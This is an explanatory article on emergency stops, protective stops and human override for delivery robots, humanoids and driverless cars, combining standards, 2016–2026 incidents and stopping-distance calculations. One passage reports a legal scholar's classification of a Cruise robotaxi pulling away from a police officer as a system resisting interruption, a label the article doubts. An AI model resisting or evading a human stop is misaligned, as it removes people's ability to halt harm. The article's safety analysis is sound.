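# Emergency stops and human override for autonomous machines in public places

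## Emergency stops, protective stops and overrides: the basic terms

An emergency stop is a function that lets a person end a machine's dangerous movement with one action, usually pressing a red button. It comes from factories, where trained workers stand near the machine and know where the button is. Autonomous machines, which use their own sensors to carry out tasks without a person steering them, now also work on pavements, in shopping centres, on public roads and in the air. Most people who encounter them there are untrained, and many would not know whether the machine has a stop button.

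On 7 July 2016, a 16-month-old boy ran towards a K5 security robot that was patrolling the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California. The K5, made by Knightscope, is five feet tall and weighs 300 pounds (136 kg). *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Crowe, 2016) gives two accounts of what happened next. The boy's mother said that the robot hit his head, that he fell face down and that the robot kept moving. Knightscope said that the robot veered left to avoid him, that he ran backwards into its front quarter and that it then stopped. The boy had a scrape and some swelling.

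Engineers have separate names for the different ways the robot could have been stopped. The child's parents were closest, but neither account mentions a stop button or anyone looking for one. The robot's own sensors could also have stopped it. Knightscope said that the robot did stop, but also that its sensors registered no vibration alert and its motors did not fault as they would on meeting an obstacle. A person watching from a control room might also have stopped it, given a live picture and a fast enough connection.

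### The kinds of stop

ISO 13850 is the general standard on emergency stops from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines an emergency stop as a function, started by a single human action, that averts or reduces hazards to people, the machine or the work in progress (ISO, 2015). The function includes both the button, called the "emergency stop device", and everything that responds to it, so a robot can have a working button without a working emergency stop.

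Once someone presses the emergency stop, it takes priority over the machine's other operations and stays in force until a person deliberately resets it. The reset must not restart the machine, which requires a separate command. On an ABB industrial robot arm, for example, a worker resets the emergency stop button and then presses a second button, Motors On. ISO treats the emergency stop as a complement to other safeguards, not a replacement for them.

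A machine's safety sensors or safety controls trigger a protective stop without human action, for instance when a laser scanner detects a leg too close to the wheels. Restarting is also easier than after an emergency stop. ABB, which calls this a safety stop, requires no recovery procedure, and the operator only restores power to the motors. Some machines restore power automatically. On one mobile warehouse robot, it returns after two seconds if the scanner caused the stop, but after an emergency stop somebody has to press the ON button on the robot. According to Knightscope, the K5 resumed its patrol once the adults had picked up the child and the path was clear. In this respect its behaviour looks like a protective stop, because after an emergency stop it would have stayed where it was.

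A normal stop is the ordinary end of a movement, such as a delivery robot halting at a customer's door. An operator or the machine's own program triggers it, and an ordinary start command ends it. According to the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions, the European Union's Machinery Directive requires a control for the normal stop as well as the emergency stop. The 2025 standards for factory robots treat the normal stop as a safety function, a function whose failure can immediately increase the risk to people.

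With a hold-to-run control, the machine moves only while a person keeps the control pressed. Letting go stops the machine, and pressing again restarts it without a reset. The enabling device on factory robots is similar. The German accident insurers' association DGUV describes it as an extra hand control that permits movement while someone holds it but must not start any movement on its own. Either control would suit a technician walking a robot down the ramp of a van, but not a robot that is supposed to cross town alone, because somebody would have to hold the control for the whole trip.

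Human override, the broadest term, covers any means by which a person replaces the machine's own decision, whether by stopping it, taking over the controls or sending it to a safe place. The person may be a passenger, a drone pilot or a supervisor, which here means someone who intermittently watches autonomous machines from a distance and can give them a few orders. An emergency stop is one form of override. Other forms have no common rule for the reset, and they end when the person hands control back by whatever method the manufacturer has provided.

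An accident in Tallinn shows why the wider term is necessary. On 26 October 2026 a Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, the bus hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. Up to nine people were injured, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. An emergency stop would have helped while the robot was still on the kerb. A moment later, it would have left the robot in front of the bus, and ordering the robot off the road would have been more useful.

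Accounts differ on what the robot did afterwards. Loštšin (2026), in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, reported that it left before the police arrived, and Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, wrote that it continued on its delivery route. Starship said its telemetry placed the robot at a safe spot beside the road for several minutes. Both could be true. An emergency stop would have left less room for dispute, because it keeps a robot stopped until someone comes to reset it.

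### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

The names above depend mainly on who or what triggers the stop. Separately, the electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 classifies stops into three categories by what happens to the power. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* gives the same three categories from the American standard NFPA 79.

In a category 0 stop, the control system immediately cuts power to the motors. ABB's IRB 2600, a factory arm, does this by default when someone presses its emergency stop. Engineers call the stop uncontrolled because a robot arm may leave its programmed path before it stops. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that this can happen with the company's arms because each joint brakes as fast as it can.

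A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine slows down in a controlled way, then cuts the power once it has stopped. Universal Robots uses this category for the emergency stop on its arms, which stay on their programmed path while they brake.

Category 2 also brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on afterwards. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists it as the third option for the company's robot arms. It may be the only gentle option for a two-legged robot, which can fall on someone nearby if it loses power while standing.

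Emergency and protective stops do not correspond to fixed stop categories. On factory robots, the emergency stop is usually category 0 or 1 and the protective stop category 1 or 2, but Universal Robots also uses category 0 for a protective stop when the arm exceeds a safety limit or its safety controls develop a fault. A machine with an emergency stop may therefore coast, brake or go limp when someone uses it. ABB recommends controlled stops for its arms partly because they cause less wear. Around pedestrians, the choice depends more on where the machine ends up and what it does to the people there.

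### What changes outside the factory

ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025), the standard for industrial robots, is meant for workplaces "where the public is excluded" and the people present are working adults. Its companion standard for complete robot installations, ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025), excludes service robots to which the public can have access. These limits are sensible for a factory, where the employer decides who comes in, trains them, puts up fences where the risk calls for it and places stop buttons where people work. The machine's surroundings also change little from day to day.

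Nearly all of that is missing on a pavement. There is no fence, the operator may be in another city, and the machine travels through surroundings that change by the minute. In *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces*, Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard (2021) name three further differences: crowds, social norms (including how close to come to a stranger) and people's misbehaviour. They examined ISO 13482, the 2014 standard for personal care robots, and concluded that it lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders, because it implicitly treats the hazards of homes and offices as the same as those of a street. ISO (2014) had left fuller data on children, elderly people and pregnant women to possible future editions.

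In spring 2026, an Avride robot making deliveries for Uber bumped into a woman from behind at a street corner in Philadelphia. She kicked it, and by her account it came at her "once or twice more" before the traffic light changed and she could walk away with a scratch. Avride said that the robot was completing a turn it had already begun and that the contact was minor. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026) reported that these robots carry a QR code and a phone number that connect people to Avride. People can use these to complain, but they are far too slow for stopping a robot that is already pushing against someone's legs.

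### The machines

The heaviest of these machines weigh thousands of times as much as the lightest, and a stop that works on one may be useless or harmful on another. The table gives rough figures.

| Machine | Mass | Usual speed among people |
|---|---|---|
| Pavement delivery robot | 18–45 kg, some models about 70 kg | 6–10 km/h |
| Security robot (K5) | 136 kg | about 1.6 km/h |
| Large floor-cleaning robot | several hundred kg with a full tank | walking pace or slower |
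| Humanoid or four-legged robot | about 15–90 kg | walking pace, some models faster |
| Driverless car | about 2 tonnes | ordinary traffic speed |
| Drone | under 1 kg to tens of kg | hovering to 50 km/h or more |

The range for delivery robots comes from Humanoid Liability's *Delivery robots*, a web page about injuries and liability. Its upper limit for mass is probably too low, since Avride lists its robot at 150 pounds (68 kg). The K5 figures come from Crowe's reporting. The other rows are orders of magnitude across very different products, and a particular model can fall outside them.

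The danger a machine poses in a collision depends on its speed as well as its mass. Its kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, E = ½mv². A 136 kg K5 at 1.6 km/h carries about 14 joules, while a delivery robot with a third of that mass, moving at just under 10 km/h, carries about 160. Slowing down therefore helps even when a machine cannot stop in time, although a slow, heavy machine can still roll over a small foot. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* describes a driverless car that braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit a child. By the formula, braking removed roughly seven-eighths of the car's energy.

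### The links in a stop

For a person to stop a machine in an emergency, six things must happen in order. The person notices the danger, decides to act and reaches a control. The control sends a signal, the machine slows to a standstill, and it then holds a safe state. A safe state is a condition the machine can maintain without endangering anyone. Each step adds to the total time, and the stop fails if any step fails.

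In Philadelphia, the person did not notice the robot because it came from behind. Even a stranger who notices a robot may struggle to decide whether to stop it, because they cannot tell a fault from a clumsy turn or worry about breaking something expensive. ISO 13850 is meant to remove that burden. Under the standard, a person should be able to press the device without first considering what the stop will lead to. A designer can work out the effects in advance for a factory floor, but at a road crossing they depend on where the robot is at that moment and what is coming towards it.

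A stop control is useful only if someone can reach it. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026) reported that a parking attendant at Arizona State University is suing Starship, alleging that a robot backed into her and knocked her down. Wilkins also reports her allegation that it rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up. If that is right, a button on the robot's lid would have been easier for a passer-by to reach than for her.

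The stop signal may travel through a few centimetres of wire from a button to the motor controller, or over a mobile network from a supervisor's desk in another town. How the machine then slows down depends on its speed, mass and brakes, and on the ground. Holding the safe state is simple for a wheeled robot on a level pavement but harder on a slope. A drone in the air needs a place to land first.

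A protective stop is triggered by a sensor and a program, so a person doesn't have to notice the danger, decide to act and reach for a control. This can save a great deal of time, but the sensor must recognise the danger, and the machine must still brake and then stay safe.

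## The hazardous behaviour a stop has to end

Whether a person can prevent an injury by stopping a machine depends on three durations. The warning time, W, runs from the first visible sign of danger to the first contact with someone. The harm time, D, runs from that contact until the machine's movement can do no further damage. The stopping time, T, runs from the same first sign of danger until the machine is at a standstill.

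If T is shorter than W, the stop prevents the contact. If T is longer than W but shorter than W + D, the machine hits someone and the stop limits the harm. If T is longer than W + D, the stop comes too late for the person hit, though it may still protect somebody else.

Hazardous behaviour falls into five kinds according to when it occurs, and two of them arise only once the machine is standing still. This classification ignores cause, because a technical fault, a wrong command and a correctly working program run too close to people can all result in the same kick.

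| Behaviour | Example | What a manual stop can do |
|---|---|---|
| A single blow | A humanoid's kick | Almost nothing once the move has begun |
| Motion that continues or repeats after contact | A robot that dances on while staff hold it | Limit the harm |
| Leaving the permitted area or speed | A robot that walks off its stage | Prevent the harm, if someone notices in time |
| Unexpected restart | A parked machine that starts to roll | Prevent it, if the stop stays in force and the machine holds its position |
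| Standing still in the wrong place | A delivery robot on a road crossing | Nothing, and it may be the cause |

### A single blow

On 12 November 2025, a kindergarten class stood around a humanoid robot at the science and technology museum in Xiangyang, in Hubei, China. The fullest account is *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), from the Nanjing news outlet 紫牛新闻. One five-year-old's mother, who had watched the surveillance footage several times, said that the robot approached under a staff member's control, took two steps forward and turned with one leg raised. Her daughter had not moved. The robot's foot hit the girl's upper lip, which needed stitches, and she lost one tooth on the spot and three more afterwards.

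A leg swing takes less than a second, about as long as a person needs to notice it and react. The robot took two steps forward first, which gave a little more warning, but only to someone who knew that a kick came next. The operator was the person most likely to know, and according to the museum he had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. To stop the kick, he would have had to recognise his own mistake during the move.

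On 1 June 2026, a robot gave a boy a similar kick in the abdomen at an amusement park in the botanical garden of Urumqi, in Xinjiang. His mother said he was not seriously harmed, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) describes the video as showing the robot backing away afterwards. By then, a stop would have had no dangerous movement to end.

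A person can still prevent a blow of this kind by acting before the move begins. Someone who watches for a child coming closer, rather than for the leg going up, has several seconds of warning instead of a fraction of a second. The manager of one Chinese amusement park told the news magazine 中国新闻周刊 that an operator and a separate safety attendant supervise every show and clear people away before any large movement (*5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人*, 2026).

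A stop works only if the robot can break off its routine. In March 2026, four humanoids were performing on a stage in a shopping mall in Linyi, Shandong province. Staff had put up a warning line and repeatedly told people to keep back, but children climbed over it to touch the robots, and a robot's leg hit a boy during a martial-arts sequence. The Yicai reporter 胡 (2026), in *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？*, cites the company that had rented out the robot as saying that the robot cannot promptly interrupt a performance once it has received a command. If that is right, the staff had enough warning to act but no ordinary command that would have stopped the robot promptly. It is not established whether the robot also had a separate emergency stop, or whether anyone tried to use one.

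Zhou Di, a senior engineer whom 胡 interviewed, recommends fixed barriers and a set viewing distance for kicks and arm swings, as well as limits on the robot's joint force and range of movement. He said many shows leave out those limits to make the performance more spectacular. Barriers and force limits work without anyone having to react, so they protect against a single blow better than a stop button does. Zhou also wants an emergency stop within easy reach, but that will mostly help with longer movements.

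### Motion that continues or repeats after contact

In a video first shared on 21 March 2026, a humanoid performing in Shaanxi province spun towards the edge of its area with its arms outstretched and hit a boy in the face. It kept flailing as handlers rushed to pull it away, according to Complex's *Humanoid Robot Accidentally Slaps Boy During Public Demo in China*. The slap was too fast for a manual stop to prevent, but a stop could have ended the flailing, which endangered the handlers and anyone else within reach.

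A few weeks earlier, employees at a branch of the hot pot chain Haidilao in Cupertino, California, had a longer struggle with a dancing robot. The robot danced close to a table and slapped it, sending chopsticks and sauce flying. One employee tried to pull the robot away, two more came to help, and it kept marching in place while all three held it. The Daily Beast's *restaurant staff struggle to restrain dancing robot causing dining room chaos* described the employees fumbling with a remote control as they held on. KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* reported that staff eventually deactivated the robot, which froze in the middle of a dance move.

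The explanations differ. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware* (Ngo, 2026) reports an employee's account that someone had accidentally started a more vigorous dance mode. Haidilao told NBC News, in a statement that ThePrint reprinted, that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control" and that staff had moved it closer to the table at a guest's request. Both accounts may be true, since a working robot can run the wrong dance in the wrong place. Either way, staff needed to stop the movement quickly because the robot was next to tables where guests cook in boiling broth. The harm time was long enough for a manual stop to be useful, and an easily reached button would probably have let staff stop the robot without wrestling it.

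Holding a moving robot also puts people within reach of its limbs. *Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store* (2026), from the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes a September 2026 incident in which a humanoid kicked and punched at a customer after a push. Several employees had to restrain the robot before they could switch it off. The same month, a humanoid under test in China kicked the remote control out of an engineer's hand, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026). The test was not public, but it shows why whoever holds the stop control should stand out of the robot's reach.

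A machine can also stay in contact with a person without hitting them again. At a university sports event in Xi'an in April 2026, a humanoid robot hugged a student in the middle of a dance. She was unhurt, and the OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* (2026) attributes the hug to interference from drone signals. Stopping the motors may free a person held in a robot's arms or trap them, depending on whether the arms loosen or lock. A vehicle can drag a person along the road, as a Cruise driverless taxi did in 2023.

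The Avride robot in Philadelphia also belongs in this group. By the woman's account, it bumped her and then came at her again, which a stop after the first bump would have prevented. With all these machines, each second sooner that they stop reduces the harm, so even a slow manual stop is worth having.

### Leaving the permitted area or speed

In February 2026 a humanoid robot about 1.6 metres tall was performing in a shopping centre in Chengdu when it left its preset path and moved towards the crowd. It knocked over an elderly spectator in the front row who could not get out of the way in time, causing soft-tissue bruising. 中国新闻周刊 reported that the performance area had no physical barrier. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) attributes the collision to a malfunction, but the type of fault is not established.

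A manual stop is most likely to work against this kind of behaviour, because the machine has to cover some distance before it reaches anyone. The warning time is roughly that distance divided by the machine's speed. If a robot walks at 1 metre per second towards people 3 metres away, they have 3 seconds. People in a front row half a metre from the stage would have half a second.

The warning time only starts once somebody recognises that the robot has left its planned path, though, and spectators do not know that path. Even the operator may mistake the robot's first wrong step for part of the show. A line on the floor makes the judgement easier, since any robot that crosses it is in the wrong place. An electronic fence compares the machine's position with a stored boundary, so nobody has to make the judgement. According to 胡, the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area is trying out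 such fences at fixed venues, alongside a safety officer at each show.

Bystanders find it harder to judge whether a machine is going too fast than whether it has crossed a line. Excess speed also gives them less warning and makes the machine take longer to brake. By the time someone sees that a delivery robot is going too fast, they may have too little time to stop it, so a speed limit in the robot's own controls is more useful against speeding than a stop button.

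### Unexpected restart

People come closer to a machine that has stopped. A parent picks up a child next to it, or a technician reaches into a wheel. If the machine then moves, they have almost no warning, and nobody will stop it again before it touches someone.

A manual emergency stop can prevent such a restart only if someone presses it beforehand, because the machine must then be reset before it can move again. A protective stop that ends by itself does not prevent the restart. That may be acceptable when the machine's scanner covers the whole area around it, but it is less acceptable when the scanner has a blind spot where a child could be lying.

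A machine may also drive off when nobody has given it a technical stop command. In 2022 a Cruise driverless taxi in San Francisco pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) classes this as one of only two cases, among more than a thousand AI incidents, in which a system resisted interruption. That label may be too strong here. An officer who waves a car to the kerb doesn't trigger an emergency stop, so the car may have been following its ordinary driving program.

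Gravity can move a machine after it has been shut down. Perez recounts the disaster at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, where an engineer parked an oil train on a slope on 5 July 2013 with too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on its air brakes. When a locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut off its fuel and opened the cab's electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. With no locomotive running, the air pressure leaked away, and shortly before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Shutting down the locomotive was the right response to the fire, but it caused the air brakes to fail. A wheeled robot shut down on a steep pavement could also roll away if its brakes need power to hold.

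### Standing still in the wrong place

A stationary machine can be dangerous because other things are moving. The bus in Tallinn, a cyclist coming round a corner and an ambulance behind a stranded robotaxi each have a speed and braking distance that no button on the machine can change.

An emergency stop can create or prolong an obstruction, because the machine may block a crossing until a technician arrives to reset it. In addition to a supervisor's order to clear the road, it would help if people nearby could push the machine aside.

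### Barriers, sensing and controls in three accidents

The three accidents that drew the most attention in 2026, in Xiangyang, Shaanxi and Xinjiang, each began with a single blow. The outcome therefore depended mostly on what stood between the robot and the children, what the robot could detect and what the operator did beforehand, and much of that is still unknown.

| Accident | Barriers | Sensing | Who held the controls |
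|---|---|---|---|
| Xiangyang, November 2025 | No fixed barrier, warning line or attendant, according to the family | Not established | An employee of the company that runs the museum's operations |
| Shaanxi, March 2026 | A cordon around the robot, according to Complex | Reported failure to detect the boy, without published technical evidence | Not established; the moves were programmed and handlers were nearby |
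| Xinjiang, June 2026 | No fixed barrier | Not established | Not established |

Xiangyang is the best documented of the three. The operator worked full-time at the museum for Anda Chuangzhan, a Hefei company that told reporters the robot was made by Unitree. The museum said the robot was still in training and rehearsal and was not giving a scheduled show, and local authorities repeated this in 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026). The girl's mother said the class had visited specifically to watch the robot. In any case, a rehearsal would have called for keeping the children farther from the robot than at a scheduled show.

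The family repeatedly asked for the operator's qualifications, the training records, the robot's operating logs and any investigation report. 紫牛新闻 reported that they had received none of these as of late August 2026. The parties settled a few days later. Without the logs, outsiders cannot tell whether any sensor for detecting people was switched on, or how long passed between the command and the kick. It is also not known whether the operator was holding an emergency stop.

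In Shaanxi, the boy was at the edge of a cordon that marked where the robot should stay but did not keep spectators out of reach of the robot's arms. A safe viewing distance has to be measured from the farthest point a robot's hands or feet can reach, with some allowance for it drifting out of position.

The claim that the robot failed to detect the boy comes from the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi*, an entry whose summary the OECD labels as AI-generated. The claim is plausible, since the robot carried on after the blow, but the video would look the same if the robot had no way to sense people, or if it sensed them but could not interrupt the dance in response. Each of these defects needs a different remedy. The crowd may also have blocked the robot's sensors, which Zhou warns can easily happen.

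The AI Incident Database lists the Xinjiang robot as "likely" a Unitree G1 and the cause of the kick as not established. The subheading of Prada's article attributes the view that the robot was working "as intended" to engineers, but the article names none of them and gives no details. The video fits a programmed kick as well as it fits a fault. If the kick was programmed, the mistake was to run the program with children standing so close.

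### How often a harmful AI system is stopped

Individual accidents are poor evidence of how common stops are. Perez tried to count them in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI that a non-profit maintains. Its May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 of these to develop his questions and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, answer them for the other 1,400. Neither model had access to the other's answers, and Perez settled disagreements by rules he had fixed before applying them to the whole set.

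The models first classified incidents by whether AI was central to the harm, which removed 187 and left 1,213. They then recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system. In 972 incidents, about 80%, nothing did. Institutions stopped the system in most of the other 241, including companies withdrawing a product (76 cases), authorities (58) and courts (41). A technical cutoff inside the system stopped it in only 32.

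Most of these stops are much broader than an emergency stop. Perez counted Uber's suspension of its test programme after the fatal crash in Tempe as a stop, although it came too late for the person the car had hit. He did not count the Stanford Shopping Center's withdrawal of its K5 robots after the collision with the toddler, because he held that a withdrawal after a completed harm is not a stop. These classifications are hard to reconcile. The 80% figure is therefore a rough measure of how seldom anyone interrupts a harmful system, and it does not measure how often a stop button fails.

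The models also classified incidents by whether a stop was feasible, using four categories: available and used, available but unused, possible but missing, or impossible even in principle. No incident fell into the last category. Of the 972 incidents in which no stop was used, a stop was available in 340 and possible but missing in 632. For those 632, Perez recorded whether the technology or the legal authority to use it was missing.

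Across all types of harm, the authority was missing in 506 cases and the technology in 126. For physical harm the proportions were reversed, with the technology missing in 51 cases and the authority in 13. Of those 51 cases, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, where the harm was mostly self-harm or the result of bad medical advice. Another 15 involved vehicles, 9 involved robots, and the other 9 were a mix that included navigation apps and missile defence.

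So for machines that move among people, the finding that most physical harms occurred where there was no technical means to stop them rests on about two dozen cases. It also leaves out incidents in which a stop was available and nobody used it. In the two examples Perez describes, the K5 and a Tesla that drove under a lorry in 2016, the missing technology was real-time hazard detection, which a better stop button would not have provided. His figures support automatic stops more than manual ones, and the kicks in Xiangyang and Xinjiang suggest the same.

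The judgements behind the numbers are uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of the retained incidents, but agreed on feasibility in only 60%. The feasibility score, corrected for chance agreement, was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed 5. He has no agreement figure for the split between missing technology and missing authority, and he calls the breakdown by type of harm exploratory.

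The reports are another weakness. Perez codes the K5 collision as one without a stop, but the accounts conflict on that point. Knightscope said the robot was already stationary when the boy ran into it, so there was no movement to stop (KTVU, *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident*). His mother said it ran over his foot (Gizmodo, *shopping centre suspends security robot after it clobbered a toddler*, 2016), which a quick stop after the first contact might have prevented.

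Databases also depend on what the press reports and when. The OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* lists the Xiangyang kick under August 2026, nine months after it happened. As Perez notes, a stop that prevents an injury is less likely to be reported, so a catalogue of incidents cannot show how many people stops have protected.

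## How long a human-triggered stop takes and how far the machine travels

A catalogue of incidents can show that nobody stopped a machine, but not how much room a person would have needed to stop it. A short calculation gives an estimate. While someone notices the danger and presses a control, the machine carries on at its old speed. It then brakes and rolls some way further. From the first visible sign of danger to standstill, it covers the distance

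d = v(t_person + t_signal + t_machine) + v²/(2a)

where v is the machine's speed at the start and a is its deceleration, the speed it loses in each second of braking. The three times are the delays before braking begins: the person's, the signal's and the machine's own.

The first part of the formula is speed multiplied by time. The second part is the braking distance. A machine that brakes at a constant rate takes v/a seconds to stop and averages a speed of v/2, so it travels v²/(2a). The stopping time T is the sum of the three delays and the braking time v/a, and it has to be shorter than the warning time. Visual Expert, a website on human perception and reaction, similarly divides a car's stopping distance into reaction, brake response and braking.

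Doubling the speed doubles the distance the machine travels during the delays before braking and quadruples its braking distance. At walking pace, the machine covers most of its stopping distance during those delays, while at the speed of a car both distances are large.

### Measuring each term

The person's delay runs from the first visible sign of danger until the control sends its signal. Experimenters measure it by making a robot do something wrong and timing how long the person takes to press the stop button. *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) reports a Japanese experiment from 1984 in which subjects pressed a button that should have raised a robot arm, but the arm came towards them instead. They hit the stop button after 0.53 seconds on average. Two standard deviations above that average is 1.42 seconds.

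*Somatic Safety* (2025) describes a dance workshop where a woman watching a robot arm, with her hand poised over the red button, pressed it about two seconds after the arm turned towards a dancer's legs. The 1.5 seconds used in the cases below therefore suits someone who is already watching and has a hand near the control. A passer-by who first has to find the button would need longer.

The signal delay is the time between the button press and the command reaching the motor controller. It is negligible over a short wire but needs testing over radio. *Athena* (2026), a paper on a rescue robot, reports response times for a radio emergency stop switched a thousand times in each of five settings.

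The machine's own delay runs from the arrival of the command until the brakes take hold. Manufacturers often publish a single figure that combines this delay with the braking time. In Doosan Robotics' *Measurement Methods and Conditions*, for example, a robot arm's stop time runs from when the stop signal is generated until all joints are still. Adding v/a to such a figure in the formula would count the braking time twice. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives separate values for one robot arm: 0.1 seconds to react to the stop command and 0.43 seconds to come to rest.

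The deceleration comes from a brake test. MiR's *Test braking distance*, written for installers of the company's mobile robots, calls for tests with the heaviest and the lightest load, in each speed range and on the steepest downward slope in the robot's work area. A downward slope greatly increases the braking distance of a machine with weak brakes. On a 10% descent, gravity reduces the deceleration by almost 1 m/s², so a robot that brakes at 2 m/s² on the flat needs about twice the braking distance.

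In *Measurement of Overall Stopping Performance with Emergency Stop Operation Characteristics for Robots*, Ikeda and Suzuki (2015) proposed measuring the person's response and the machine's stop together, using 3D motion analysis to record the path and timing of the person's movement towards the button. They wanted to find the best place for the button, since a badly placed one lengthens the person's delay.

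### A pavement robot, a car and a kick

The table applies the formula to a pavement robot and a driverless car. Both cases allow 1.5 seconds for the person and 0.2 seconds for the signal and the machine together. The last row leaves out the person and assumes that sensors detect the danger within the same 0.2 seconds.

| | Pavement robot | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.5 m/s (5.4 km/h) | 13.4 m/s (48 km/h) |
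| Deceleration | 2 m/s² | 7 m/s² |
| Distance during the person's delay | 2.25 m | 20.1 m |
| Distance during the other delays | 0.3 m | 2.7 m |
| Braking distance | 0.56 m | 12.8 m |
| Total if a person triggers the stop | 3.1 m | 35.6 m |
| Total if sensors trigger the stop | 0.9 m | 15.5 m |

The person's delay accounts for almost three-quarters of the distance the pavement robot travels before stopping and more than half of the car's. The robot takes about 2.5 seconds to stop, and the car takes about 3.6.

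Published figures for real delivery robots give a similar stopping distance when a person triggers the stop. Starship gives its robots' speed as about 4 mph, or 1.8 m/s. Templeton, an adviser to the company, wrote in *Starship delivery robots getting ready to deliver in London, Germany, Bern* (2016) that they can stop in under 30 cm, but he did not give the speed, load or surface. If he meant full speed, the robots brake at more than 5 m/s², which is hard braking even for a car. If a person triggered the stop, such a robot would travel about 3 m before it started to brake and about 3.3 m in total, slightly farther than the robot in the table. If its sensors triggered the stop, it would travel about 0.7 m in total.

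Some delivery robots are much faster. New Atlas gives the top speed of Serve Robotics' third-generation model as 11 mph, or 4.9 m/s. At that speed, a human-triggered stop takes about 14 m if the robot brakes at 2 m/s² and nearly 11 m at 5 m/s². A supervisor watching through the robot's cameras would have to recognise the danger from that far away.

The car's figures in the table are based on braking at 7 m/s², a assumed value for hard braking on a dry road. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the total distance rises from 36 m to 45 m. The figures are also based on the car responding to its human as quickly as an ordinary car responds to a driver, which is optimistic when the human is a passenger looking for a button or a supervisor in another city.

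The third case is a humanoid's kick. Suppose the foot takes half a second from leaving the floor to reaching a child. A person who needs 1.5 seconds to react presses the button one second after the blow. In a small experiment by Helander and colleagues, where subjects were waiting for the robot to go wrong, the fastest average reaction time was about 0.25 seconds. If the signal and the machine's response take another 0.2 seconds, 0.05 seconds remain to brake the leg. The half-second is a guess, but the kick would have to be several times slower before a person with ordinary reactions could interrupt it.

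A stop that comes slightly too late to prevent a collision can still reduce the impact speed, but only within a narrow range of distances. The pavement robot in the table travels 2.55 m before it begins to brake. It would hit a person standing 3 m away at about 0.7 m/s, less than half its original speed, but would hit a person standing 2.5 m away at full speed.

A few hundredths of a second can determine whether a car stops before hitting someone. The driverless car that hit a child outside an elementary school had slowed from 17 mph to just under 6 mph at impact. At a braking rate of 7 m/s², it would have needed another half metre to stop, a distance it covered in about 0.07 seconds at its original speed.

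### The highest speed at which a person can still stop the machine

A designer usually knows the free distance and wants to know how fast the machine may go. Let L be the distance between the machine and the person when the danger first shows, and t the sum of the three delays. Setting d equal to L and solving for the speed gives

v_max = √(a²t² + 2aL) − at

The next table applies this to the same two machines and changes only the person's delay. The decelerations and the 0.2 seconds for the signal and the machine stay the same.

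| Person's delay | Pavement robot, 1 m free | Pavement robot, 3 m free | Car, 20 m free |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (sensors) | 5.9 km/h | 11.1 km/h | 55 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 3.7 km/h | 8.4 km/h | 45 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 2.0 km/h | 5.2 km/h | 31 km/h |
| 3 s | 1.1 km/h | 3.2 km/h | 20 km/h |

A robot that relies on a person to stop it would have to move very slowly on a busy pavement, where it often has only 1 m of free distance. With 3 m, it could move at a walking pace if the person triggers the stop within 1.5 seconds. If the person takes 3 seconds, its maximum safe speed falls by about 40%.

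A small added delay lowers the highest speed from which the machine can stop in the free distance. The percentage drop is roughly the added delay divided by the total stopping time. With 3 m free and a 1.5-second delay, the pavement robot stops in about 2.4 seconds, including the delay, so another tenth of a second of hesitation lowers its highest speed by about 4%.

Shortening the person's delay raises this robot's highest speed much more than improving its brakes. With 3 m of free distance, doubling the deceleration to 4 m/s² raises the highest speed from 5.2 to 5.7 km/h, while halving the person's delay to 0.75 seconds raises it to 7.4 km/h. As the delay grows, the braking distance matters less and the highest speed approaches L/t, the free distance divided by the delay.

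Safety engineers have set a speed limit this way before. The Japanese experiment with the malfunctioning robot arm led to a recommended limit of 14 cm/s for arms that a worker is programming at close range. In 1.42 seconds, an arm at that speed moves 19.8 cm, and the researchers expected a worker's face to be 20 to 30 cm away. The American and international limit at the time was 25 cm/s, at which the arm would move about 35 cm in that time. Helander and colleagues called that limit "clearly arbitrary". Neither distance includes the arm's stopping distance, so even the Japanese limit left almost no margin for the slowest subjects.

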